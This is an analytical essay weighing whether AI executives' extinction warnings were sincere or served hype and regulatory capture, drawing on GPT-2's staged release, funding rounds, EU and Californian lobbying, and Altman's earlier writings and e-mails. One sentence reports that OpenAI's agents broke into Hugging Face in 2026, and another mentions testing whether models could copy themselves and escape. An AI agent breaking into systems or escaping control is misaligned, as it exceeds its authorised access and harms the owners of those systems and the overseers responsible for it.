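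OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways malicious people might use such a system: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and mass-producing abuse, spam and fraudulent e-mails. The list did not include extinction. OpenAI withheld the training data, the code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). It released a technical paper and a smaller version of the model, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 percent of the full size.

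OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped only to gain time for discussion. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at OpenAI. That fits the idea that danger attracts recruits, but the company's much calmer announcement of the full release ended the same way.

Many people were unimpressed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. By March, a former OpenAI intern was discussing, in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), accusations that the organisation wanted publicity. The model itself impressed him. He had worked on similar systems in 2016 and struggled to find a single plausible sentence in their output, so GPT-2's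 story about English-speaking unicorns shocked him.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May it published a version about a quarter of the full size and shared the larger ones with selected partners, and in August it published a version half the full size. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had made their own copies of GPT-2. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI's staff said that results like this made them more cautious.

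Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the first announcement. To justify the release, OpenAI cited a further Cornell survey in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the half-size version that anyone could already download, so the last step seemed to add little danger. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, which OpenAI considered too low a rate to rely on. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

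Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear in this episode "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry". He credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adjust to each one. By calling it a worry, he was claiming that OpenAI had made an honest mistake. His recollection is weak evidence, because he was unlikely to call the episode a publicity stunt and his version ends with OpenAI discovering one of its most important ideas. The original post also does not list him as an author. Its listed authors include Sutskever and both Amodeis, who signed the extinction statement four years later.

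OpenAI's actions in 2019 are better evidence than Altman's later interpretation of them. Its researchers said what they feared, paid attention to outside studies of whether it was happening, and released the model when the extra danger looked small. An organisation that only wanted its model to seem dangerous had little reason to commission research that might show otherwise, or to let everyone download the model and check. But fame was useful to OpenAI that year, as it set up a profit-making company in March and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. A sincere organisation that was also good at publicity might have acted in much the same way.

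The episode damages OpenAI's reputation as a forecaster. If its researchers overestimated the harm from a text generator, they could be overestimating the danger of superintelligence too. That is a reason to doubt their judgement, but the hype charge is that they were dishonest.

### Did the warnings follow the money?

If the warnings were a sales pitch, they should have come when the companies were trying to raise money. Here are the main statements and deals from 2023 and 2024.

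| When | What the leaders said | What was happening with money |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Altman describes the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us" | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
| May 2023 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sign the extinction statement | A week earlier, Anthropic announces that it has raised $450 million |
| November 2023 | Altman says he doesn't think everyone will go extinct | In September, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic |
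| September 2024 | Altman foresees "massive prosperity" in "The Intelligence Age" | OpenAI is about to close a round of around $6 billion |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace* | Anthropic is seeking more money, and Amazon adds $4 billion in November |

Each warning in the first two rows appears beside a deal, but the calm statements of 2024 appear beside multibillion-dollar deals too. AI companies need huge sums for chips and electricity, and they raise money so often that almost anything their leaders say will fall close to a funding round.

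A statement that coincides with fundraising is only weak evidence of insincerity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company is raising money, or has just announced a deal, in eight months out of twelve. Two-thirds of its leader's honest statements would fall in those months by chance. Suppose also that a purely strategic leader would place nine-tenths of his statements there. The likelihood ratio for a statement made in those months is two-thirds divided by nine-tenths, or about 0.74. A reader who thought the speaker 75 percent likely to be sincere should lower that to 69 percent. If the company is always raising money, the ratio is one, and the timing should not change her estimate.

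The order of events also counts against the charge that the warnings were hype. Microsoft had committed its money four months before the extinction statement, and Anthropic had raised its $450 million a week before Amodei signed. The statement cannot have caused either investment, though it might have helped with later deals, such as Amazon's. Earlier warnings could have caused them, but by January 2023 OpenAI had much more persuasive things to show investors. It had released ChatGPT in November and, according to Merchant, was aiming for revenue of $1 billion in 2024.

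Defenders of the companies emphasize *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei describes how wonderful the future could be. They argue that he would not have chosen a fundraising season to publish it if talk of doom attracted investors. This does count against the idea that investors want to hear about danger. A critic could answer that investors liked awe in 2023, when the technology was new, and wanted reassurance in 2024, once the novelty had worn off. That is possible, but she would need evidence that investors' tastes changed, apart from the change in the executives' tone. Otherwise, she is assuming that investors wanted to hear whatever the executives said.

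### Other executives who profited from AI

Lovely's catalogue of technology executives' statements about extinction provides a different check. If talking about extinction makes AI look valuable, everyone who sells AI has a reason to do it. Nvidia had perhaps gained more than any other company, with its market value rising from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Any rumour that AI was about to become overwhelmingly powerful should have helped it sell chips. Yet Huang, its chief executive, told *The New Yorker* that he had never once worried about AI.

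The heads of other large firms mostly sounded the same. Nadella talked about abundance for all eight billion people. Bezos said in December 2023 that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. His successor at Amazon, Andy Jassy, promised shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits would "astound us all" and did not mention extinction. Zuckerberg, who had called the fear hysterical in 2016, later became more careful, but he still said that nothing his company or others would be working on in the next year came close to posing such a risk.

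There are exceptions. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told CBS in April 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement while his boss was telling reporters not to worry. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation and avoided the question. Still, most of these men promoted AI without frightening anyone, by making enormous claims for its power and leaving out the danger. Since a company can seem powerful without warning of extinction, anyone who calls the warnings hype has to explain why three laboratories chose the stranger method.

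Lovely's readers raised the usual objection, that young laboratories need attention and talent more than established firms do. One good way to recruit researchers who could earn a fortune elsewhere is to tell them that humanity's future depends on their work. This objection is serious, and it makes Huang's calm weaker evidence about Altman's motives than it first seems.

But if the rejoinder is right, other young laboratories should warn of extinction too. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, and DeepSeek in China have not, though they compete for the same talent and attention. Both let anyone download many of their models, which would be hard to defend if they also said that such models might one day kill everybody. So perhaps only young laboratories that keep their models to themselves have an incentive to warn. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic well but fits Google DeepMind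 poorly, since Google has owned it since 2014 and it had no outside investors to impress when Hassabis signed the statement.

The theory has now needed a new condition for each company that didn't fit. Each condition is reasonable, but together they leave the theory explaining only the two companies it was designed around. A critic could test it properly by saying in advance which kinds of company would issue warnings if the theory were true, and then checking new companies.

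The charge of hype is most plausible when applied to recruitment, though warning of extinction is an odd way to hype a company. The researchers most likely to join a laboratory because of such warnings are those who already take the danger seriously. A leader who only pretended to share their fears would fill his company with people well placed to notice the pretence and likely to leave in anger. A sincere leader would recruit in the same way, so success in hiring does not show whether the warnings were sincere.

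### Has anyone measured the effect?

The hype charge rests on the empirical claim that talk of danger makes a company look more capable or raises its value. People tend to treat this as obvious. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, state flatly that talking about existential risk benefits technology companies, and list gains including better publicity, easier recruitment, more investment and favourable regulation. They cite other commentators for this list but measure nothing themselves. They add that media companies profit too, because doom attracts readers and because people tend to think pessimists intelligent and optimists naive. Yet earlier in the paper, they list whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk as a question on which people disagree. They also recommend settling contentious claims by experiment where possible, and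 this claim would be a good one to test first.

No published study seems to have tested whether warnings of extinction raise investment or make a company's products seem more capable. The philosopher Torben Swoboda and his colleagues examined the argument and found no evidence that talk of risk had caused the investment. The effect may still exist, but without a study, anyone who says the warnings were profitable or bad for business is guessing.

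The claim would not be very hard to test. A researcher could randomly assign investors to three groups and give each a description of the same AI company. The first group would read only a plain description of its products. The second would also read a prediction by its chief executive that AI will transform the economy, and the third would read the description, the prediction and his warning that AI might cause human extinction. Each investor would then estimate what the company is worth and how capable its models are. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the warning from that of the prediction. If their estimates were the same, the warning would have added nothing. If the third group's estimates were lower, that would suggest executives had been hurting their companies by being candid about the danger.

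Share prices are less help because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2023 and had no daily share price that could jump after a warning. The big firms that had invested in them did too much other business for the effect of one sentence about extinction to show up clearly in their share prices.

Even a large effect in the experiment would show only that the warnings made the companies look more valuable. To show that Altman or Amodei gave the warnings for that reason, a critic would need more direct evidence of motive, such as an investor presentation that used extinction as a selling point, or a message in which one of them admitted he didn't believe his own warnings.

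## Were the warnings a way to get rules that suited the companies?

Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, and some critics concluded that he had wanted the agency all along. They accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Others think he and his peers wanted to avoid strict rules, and talked about a distant catastrophe so that lawmakers would neglect the harm AI was already doing and leave current products alone.

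### A barrier or a distraction

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, made the best-known case for the barrier version in October 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". He called licensing AI a "colossally dumb idea". Business Insider quoted him as saying the fear had been "a weapon for lobbyists". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further that week and accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun's employer also had a stake, because Meta was giving its models away.

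Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives point to future dangers to make present ones look small. He wrote the piece for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He considers the tactic new, and contrasts it with that of the cigarette executives who met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives wanted to escape laws such as the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation, while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. He doubts that they needed a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and pushed it.

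These two versions predict opposite lobbying. A company that wants a barrier should ask for strict, binding rules and object when a bill exempts small firms. A company that wants a distraction should resist binding rules on what it sells now, and prefer voluntary promises or rules for machines that don't exist yet. Companies may have had different plans or changed them over time. But if a critic counts both support for a law and opposition to it as capture, no lobbying record could refute the critic's theory.

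Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco can also support the view that the warnings were sincere. He says the nuclear industry, too, always played down the risk of accidents. If companies facing regulation nearly always deny the danger, a warning is an odd choice for a company that only wants to avoid rules, and is more likely to come from someone who believes it. This inference is weaker if the company could have profited from strict rules.

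### How a strict rule can pay

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how a company can gain from a cost it bears if that cost hurts its competitors more. They called this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose every AI developer needs a licence that costs $10 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in sales, but half for a firm with $20 million, which would probably close. If ten firms of that size close and the big one picks up a quarter of their combined $200 million in sales, its revenue rises by $50 million. If 40 percent of that is profit, it gains $20 million, or $10 million after paying for the licence.

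Now suppose the law exempts any firm with less than $500 million in revenue. The ten small firms stay open, so the big one has paid $10 million without losing a competitor. A firm that grows large enough to need the licence spends 2 percent of its revenue on it, which is a burden but seldom enough to close the firm. So anyone who suspects a company of wanting a barrier should look first at which firms its proposal exempts.

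The burden of a licensing law is only partly financial. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an agency with the power to withdraw licences might refuse to license downloadable models. The law could then hurt Meta more than OpenAI, although Meta is far richer. Ng and LeCun had good reason to worry about this.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, gave the best-known account of how selfish and sincere people end up supporting the same law. His example, in 1983, was bans on Sunday liquor sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor for a day without competition from shops. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's account to AI and described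 company heads who wanted regulation as the bootleggers.

Yandle's example shows that a law can enrich someone even if nobody lied about the reason for it, since the Baptists meant what they said. One person can also have both motives, and Altman could have feared superintelligence while seeing that a licence would do OpenAI no harm. But bootleggers have good reason to keep quiet, because an obvious beneficiary makes a poor advocate. The AI executives gave their warnings in public under their own names, which made people suspicious of the rules they were asking for. If they had cared only about the rules, they might have left the warnings to people like Hinton.

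Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". His reply is a good answer to the claim that large companies created the fear, but not to the claim that they exploited it, since companies can profit from warnings they did not start. SiliconANGLE also quoted Musk, who said that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars and not in "some startup in a garage". Musk had just founded an AI company, but his distinction is useful because a rule that applied only to giant clusters would not affect the small developers Ng wanted to protect.

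Ng sounded more cautious in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a later letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He listed several incentives to spread fear, including the chance to play the saviour or to sell compliance services to companies that new laws would burden. He also thought that people who are praised for mild warnings become more alarmist and then feel bound to stay consistent. That does not describe Altman, who sounded calmer within six months of signing the extinction statement. Ng also granted that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", which is why he usually prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

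### What OpenAI asked for in 2023

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. In Hendrix's transcript, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape. When Kennedy asked if he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job.

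Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line for needing a licence should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used to train a model, but he would prefer to go by what the model could do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the line could carry on. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences because of what might come on the way to AGI, not because of what existing models could do. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

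Altman and his co-founders said much the same six days later in OpenAI's post on superintelligence. They asked that companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" be exempt from licences and audits.

OpenAI's licensing proposal would have been a clumsy way to crush small rivals, because it exempted them and put OpenAI among the first to need a licence. It might have hindered a well-funded newcomer that was about to reach the threshold, or Meta, if its downloadable models grew powerful enough. A threshold based on persuasion could also have caught ordinary chatbots quite soon, depending on how a regulator measured it. The claim that licensing was meant as a barrier to small rivals therefore assumes that OpenAI would first get everyone to accept licensing and then have the threshold lowered. The proposal doesn't rule that out, but critics would need evidence that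 OpenAI tried it.

The distraction version fits better. In the same post, OpenAI compared the risks of current systems to those of other internet technologies, and did not want standards like those it proposed for superintelligence applied to systems "far below this bar". It was asking for light rules on everything it was selling and strict rules on things it had not built. But someone who thought ChatGPT was fairly harmless and superintelligence deadly would have asked for the same rules, so the proposal barely changes the odds that he was sincere.

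Altman's answers to the senators about present harms are harder to reconcile with the distraction version. He wanted people to know when an image was AI-generated, and thought a national privacy law would be good. When asked about machines that could sway voters, he called this one of his areas of greatest concern. He also said OpenAI was not claiming the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. These answers committed him to very little. But if he had been trying to fix the senators' attention on extinction, he probably would not have spent most of the morning on other subjects.

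Not all the big companies wanted a new agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think one was needed, and asked instead for rules on particular uses of AI. A month later, Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred to rely on existing regulators, even though Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had just signed the extinction statement. Both firms could have afforded any licence. Marcus, the industry critic, asked for the toughest regime of any witness. He wanted a review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products afterwards.

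### OpenAI and the European AI Act

A month after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission. Drafts of the AI Act would have imposed strict transparency, traceability and human oversight requirements on systems classed as "high risk". In 2022 OpenAI repeatedly argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, did not belong in that category.

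In a seven-page paper, OpenAI opposed a proposed amendment that would have treated a system as high risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. It also asked to be allowed to update its models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It gave the makers of large general models their own category with fewer duties, which OpenAI supported. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

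All this counts heavily against the barrier version. A broad high-risk label would have burdened small makers of general-purpose models more than OpenAI, yet OpenAI opposed it. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. Google and Microsoft were trying to shift costs onto their customers, as many industries do, and this explains their lobbying without a theory about extinction.

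OpenAI told Perrigo that it sent its comments in September 2022, at the request of European policymakers. That was two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the extinction statement. So the paper was not part of a private lobbying effort alongside the public warnings of May 2023, though the headline might suggest it was. It does show that OpenAI already wanted to avoid the Act's strictest duties, and so had a possible motive for distraction, before its leaders gave the 2023 warnings.

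Altman's own remarks in May 2023 are better evidence of what he wanted at the time. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, he told Reuters on 24 May that OpenAI might leave Europe if the Act overregulated AI, and on 26 May he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI's post on superintelligence came out two days before the threat, so in the same week he asked for strict rules on future systems and complained about rules on present ones. Critics can call this self-serving, but they can hardly say he was hiding what he was doing, since he did both openly.

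Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that later that year technology companies called for regulation in public while fiercely resisting any duties on general models in private. Industry accounted for 86 percent of the meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, and for 66 percent of those held by members of the European Parliament, up from 56 percent in 2019–22. These figures measure access, not what anyone asked for. But Vranken also reported that two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, lobbied against the same duties. If the largest companies had wanted rules that would keep out smaller rivals, they should have been arguing with Mistral, but by Vranken's account they were on the same side.

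### The American bills

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 tested both versions. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. The bill did not require a licence, but it focused on catastrophe and the largest developers, as Altman had recommended to the Senate.

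OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic criticised an early draft, obtained changes that weakened the bill's enforcement, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill. Ng campaigned against it, on the same side as OpenAI and Google, less than a year after he had accused big companies of scaring the public into accepting rules of this kind. Newsom vetoed the bill.

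SB 1047's high threshold exempted nearly all of OpenAI's small competitors, so a defender of the barrier version could reply, correctly, that OpenAI had no use for the bill. But Altman's own 2023 licensing proposal also exempted them, so by the same reasoning it would have been useless as a barrier too.

The distraction version explains OpenAI's opposition more easily, since the bill would have bound the company within a year or so. But distraction also looks like a bad plan, because the talk of catastrophe had helped to produce a bill that targeted OpenAI among others, and the company then had to work to stop it.

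By 2025 Altman had dropped his request for licences. On 8 May he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove barriers to AI. Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Two years earlier he had asked for tests that a model must pass before deployment. Asked whether a federal standards institute should set standards for AI, he said he didn't think it was needed, though it could help. Fortune (2025) reported that he did not want ill-considered regulation to slow America's AI efforts.

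The barrier version doesn't easily explain this reversal. OpenAI was much bigger in 2025, with more than 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, so a costly licence would have protected it better than before. A critic might say that Altman still wanted a barrier but saw that this Congress would never create one. That may be true, but then he was fitting his requests to what his audience would accept, and his 2023 request is poor evidence of a plan to shut out rivals.

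The timing doesn't fit the distraction version well. If talk of extinction kept regulators away from current products, OpenAI had the most reason to use it in 2025, when it was openly resisting regulation. Altman instead talked about American leadership and about a child in St. Louis staying up late with ChatGPT. He evidently thought a cheerful message would work better on senators who disliked regulation. His calm in 2025 therefore looks at least as useful as his alarm in 2023 to a company that wanted light rules.

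The accusation that companies wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors is now more plausible against Anthropic, because it has kept supporting binding laws. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A month later David Sacks, who then advised President Trump on AI, accused it of regulatory capture through fear-mongering. But the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they bind Anthropic and not the small start-ups it is accused of trying to keep out. The law does still suit Anthropic, because it mostly requires what the company was already doing and makes competitors of similar size bear the same expense.

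Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded opposite sides of the argument over state AI laws in 2026. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Brockman had already given millions to Leading the Future, a political fund that wants a single, light national standard and that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. He gave his own money, so the gift is better evidence about him than about OpenAI.

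Then on 9 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. The barrier version predicts this sort of request, but the request came three years after the warnings and two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. After such an accident, a company might ask for regulation because it was frightened, embarrassed or scheming. A national law can also replace stricter state laws, an outcome OpenAI had been hoping for since SB 1047. The details would show which of these motives mattered most: whether the law overrides state laws, whom it exempts, and whether OpenAI would have to change anything it does.

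From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI mostly resisted binding rules on its products, while Anthropic accepted modest rules that spare small firms. Neither record looks much like a campaign to burden start-ups with paperwork. Any remaining charge of regulatory capture has to rest on the claim that the warnings distracted people, which depends partly on whether warnings of extinction can distract people at all.

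### Did the warnings distract anyone?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the distraction argument into explicit steps. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
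3. It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today. Together, the two premises imply that the talk does distract, so anyone who denies this must reject one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think executives dominate policy discussions because they are rich and powerful, and note that tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down danger. They also see little sign that AI companies can ignore present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in February 2024, Pichai called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. On the second premise, they argue that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that people who start worrying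 about one danger of AI may notice others. They add that frightening lawmakers would be risky because it could easily bring more regulation of current products, a point that SB 1047 supports.

The paper concedes there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased and abusive material from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small budget would have to choose between the two aims. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, but most of the paper's examples are public events that a sceptic can check.

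As with hype, even if the warnings led to rules that suited the companies, that would not prove the companies intended this. Evidence about the warnings' effects still matters, because clever people are less likely to keep using a trick that doesn't work.

The best evidence on how the public responds to such warnings comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them after seeing the results.

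Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

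The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised concern about immediate harms, by 0.18 points, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a drop. The third experiment found a smaller rise of 0.12 points, which could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

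One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same allowance, this difference just missed the usual standard for a reliable finding. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with the larger third sample and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, again consistent with chance. In the third experiment, every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

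A few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs, at least not straight away. The experiments did not test the effect of years of such headlines, or of a warning from the head of an AI company. A lobbyist who wanted a distraction would also aim it at a few hundred busy officials rather than at ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts that the findings are evidence against the idea that the warnings simply distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect institutions. Talk of extinction might still influence which experts a government consults or what it funds.

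The extinction warnings certainly reached governments. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed them as fearmongering, notes that the subject came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the speech in the European Parliament in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. According to Kayser-Bril, official lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society, and von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

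The distraction version predicts that order of events, but the same order would follow if Hinton and Bengio had persuaded her about extinction and European industry had persuaded her about the cost of regulation. The Act became law in 2024 with rules for present uses such as hiring and policing. It also had extra duties for the largest general-purpose models, and those duties were not in the Commission's first draft. In California, the warnings did even less to draw attention away from present harms. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in September 2024, and later that month he vetoed the bill about catastrophe.

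## What did the same people say earlier and in private?

The fundraising and lobbying records show what the companies could gain from the 2023 warnings, but not whether their leaders believed them. Better evidence comes from what those leaders wrote before they had AI companies to promote, and from what they told each other in private. Altman left a good deal of both, and Musk's lawsuit against him made many of their messages public.

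### Altman before OpenAI

The "greatest threat" line that Blumenthal read out in the Senate opens Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015. Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. The rest of the post argues for the claim, though the line can look like a throwaway remark when quoted alone. Altman thought a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, because they were using resources it needed, though it probably wouldn't hate them. He compared this to washing one's hands, which nobody does out of ill will towards bacteria. He remembered from his student days in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

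He was also fairly careful. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear than superhuman machines but unlikely to kill everyone, and he wouldn't say whether the machines were ten or a hundred years away. A reader can argue with his reasons, but not all of them were his own. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and anyone who had read it could have repeated its main argument without being frightened by it.

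In part 2 of the post, Altman asked the American government and all others to regulate the development of such machines. He said this would require a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point they might have to work on computers cut off from any network. He accepted that AI could solve many of humanity's problems, but said this was, in his opinion, "not the default case".

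This makes it harder to argue that he came up with the idea of a licensing agency in 2023 to protect OpenAI. He had proposed something similar eight years earlier, when he had no AI laboratory and ran a firm whose start-ups had little to gain from a new regulator. But he also wanted plenty of research money for groups that followed the rules, especially those working on safety, and that proposal was more convenient for a future founder.

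Altman's remark about the end of the world and great companies is weaker evidence. He made it at a conference held by Airbnb, and *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported it on 6 June. He also said there that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. By then he had proposed an AI laboratory to Musk. The remark also sounds like a joke, and people joke about things whether or not they are frightened of them.

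### The e-mails to Musk

Altman made that proposal in an e-mail on 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes documents from court cases, reproduced it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose researchers would receive start-up-like pay. He added that the project would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

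People don't usually wonder whether they can stop a technology unless they see some reason to stop it, and Altman had published his reason three months earlier. But in the e-mail he was also pitching to Musk, a rich man who had compared work on AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, as Platformer recalls. A sentence about stopping AI was a good way to get Musk's attention. One would expect roughly the same e-mail from a frightened man who wanted a safer laboratory as from an ambitious man who wanted a laboratory and knew what worried his potential backer.

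A month later Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In the first point he wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. The researchers could become rich, but their reward would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also wrote that Musk's public support would be "really helpful for recruiting".

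Altman's last point was about what he called "the regulation letter", evidently a public call for rules on AI. He wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking a lot about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

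Someone who thinks Altman was sincere can point out that he still planned to ask for limits on the work he was about to begin, and that he told a future partner so, even though that partner might have preferred fewer limits. He had also publicly called for regulation four months earlier, so the laboratory was not his original reason for wanting it.

A critic can point out that Altman already had the letter in mind but planned to present it as an idea that had come to him in the course of the work. He was choosing the moment and the wording for their effect. If he had only wanted rules as soon as possible, he might have published the letter at once. But waiting could also have helped the cause, since the head of an AI laboratory who asks for regulation gets more attention than an investor who does.

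The e-mail is good evidence that Altman planned how to present a warning, but it gives no sign that he disbelieved the warning. His 2023 warnings were therefore probably also planned for effect to some extent, whatever he believed.

The closest private message to the extinction statement came three months before it. On 18 February 2023, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for the hurt but said the fate of civilisation was at stake. "i agree with that," Altman replied, and asked what OpenAI should be doing differently.

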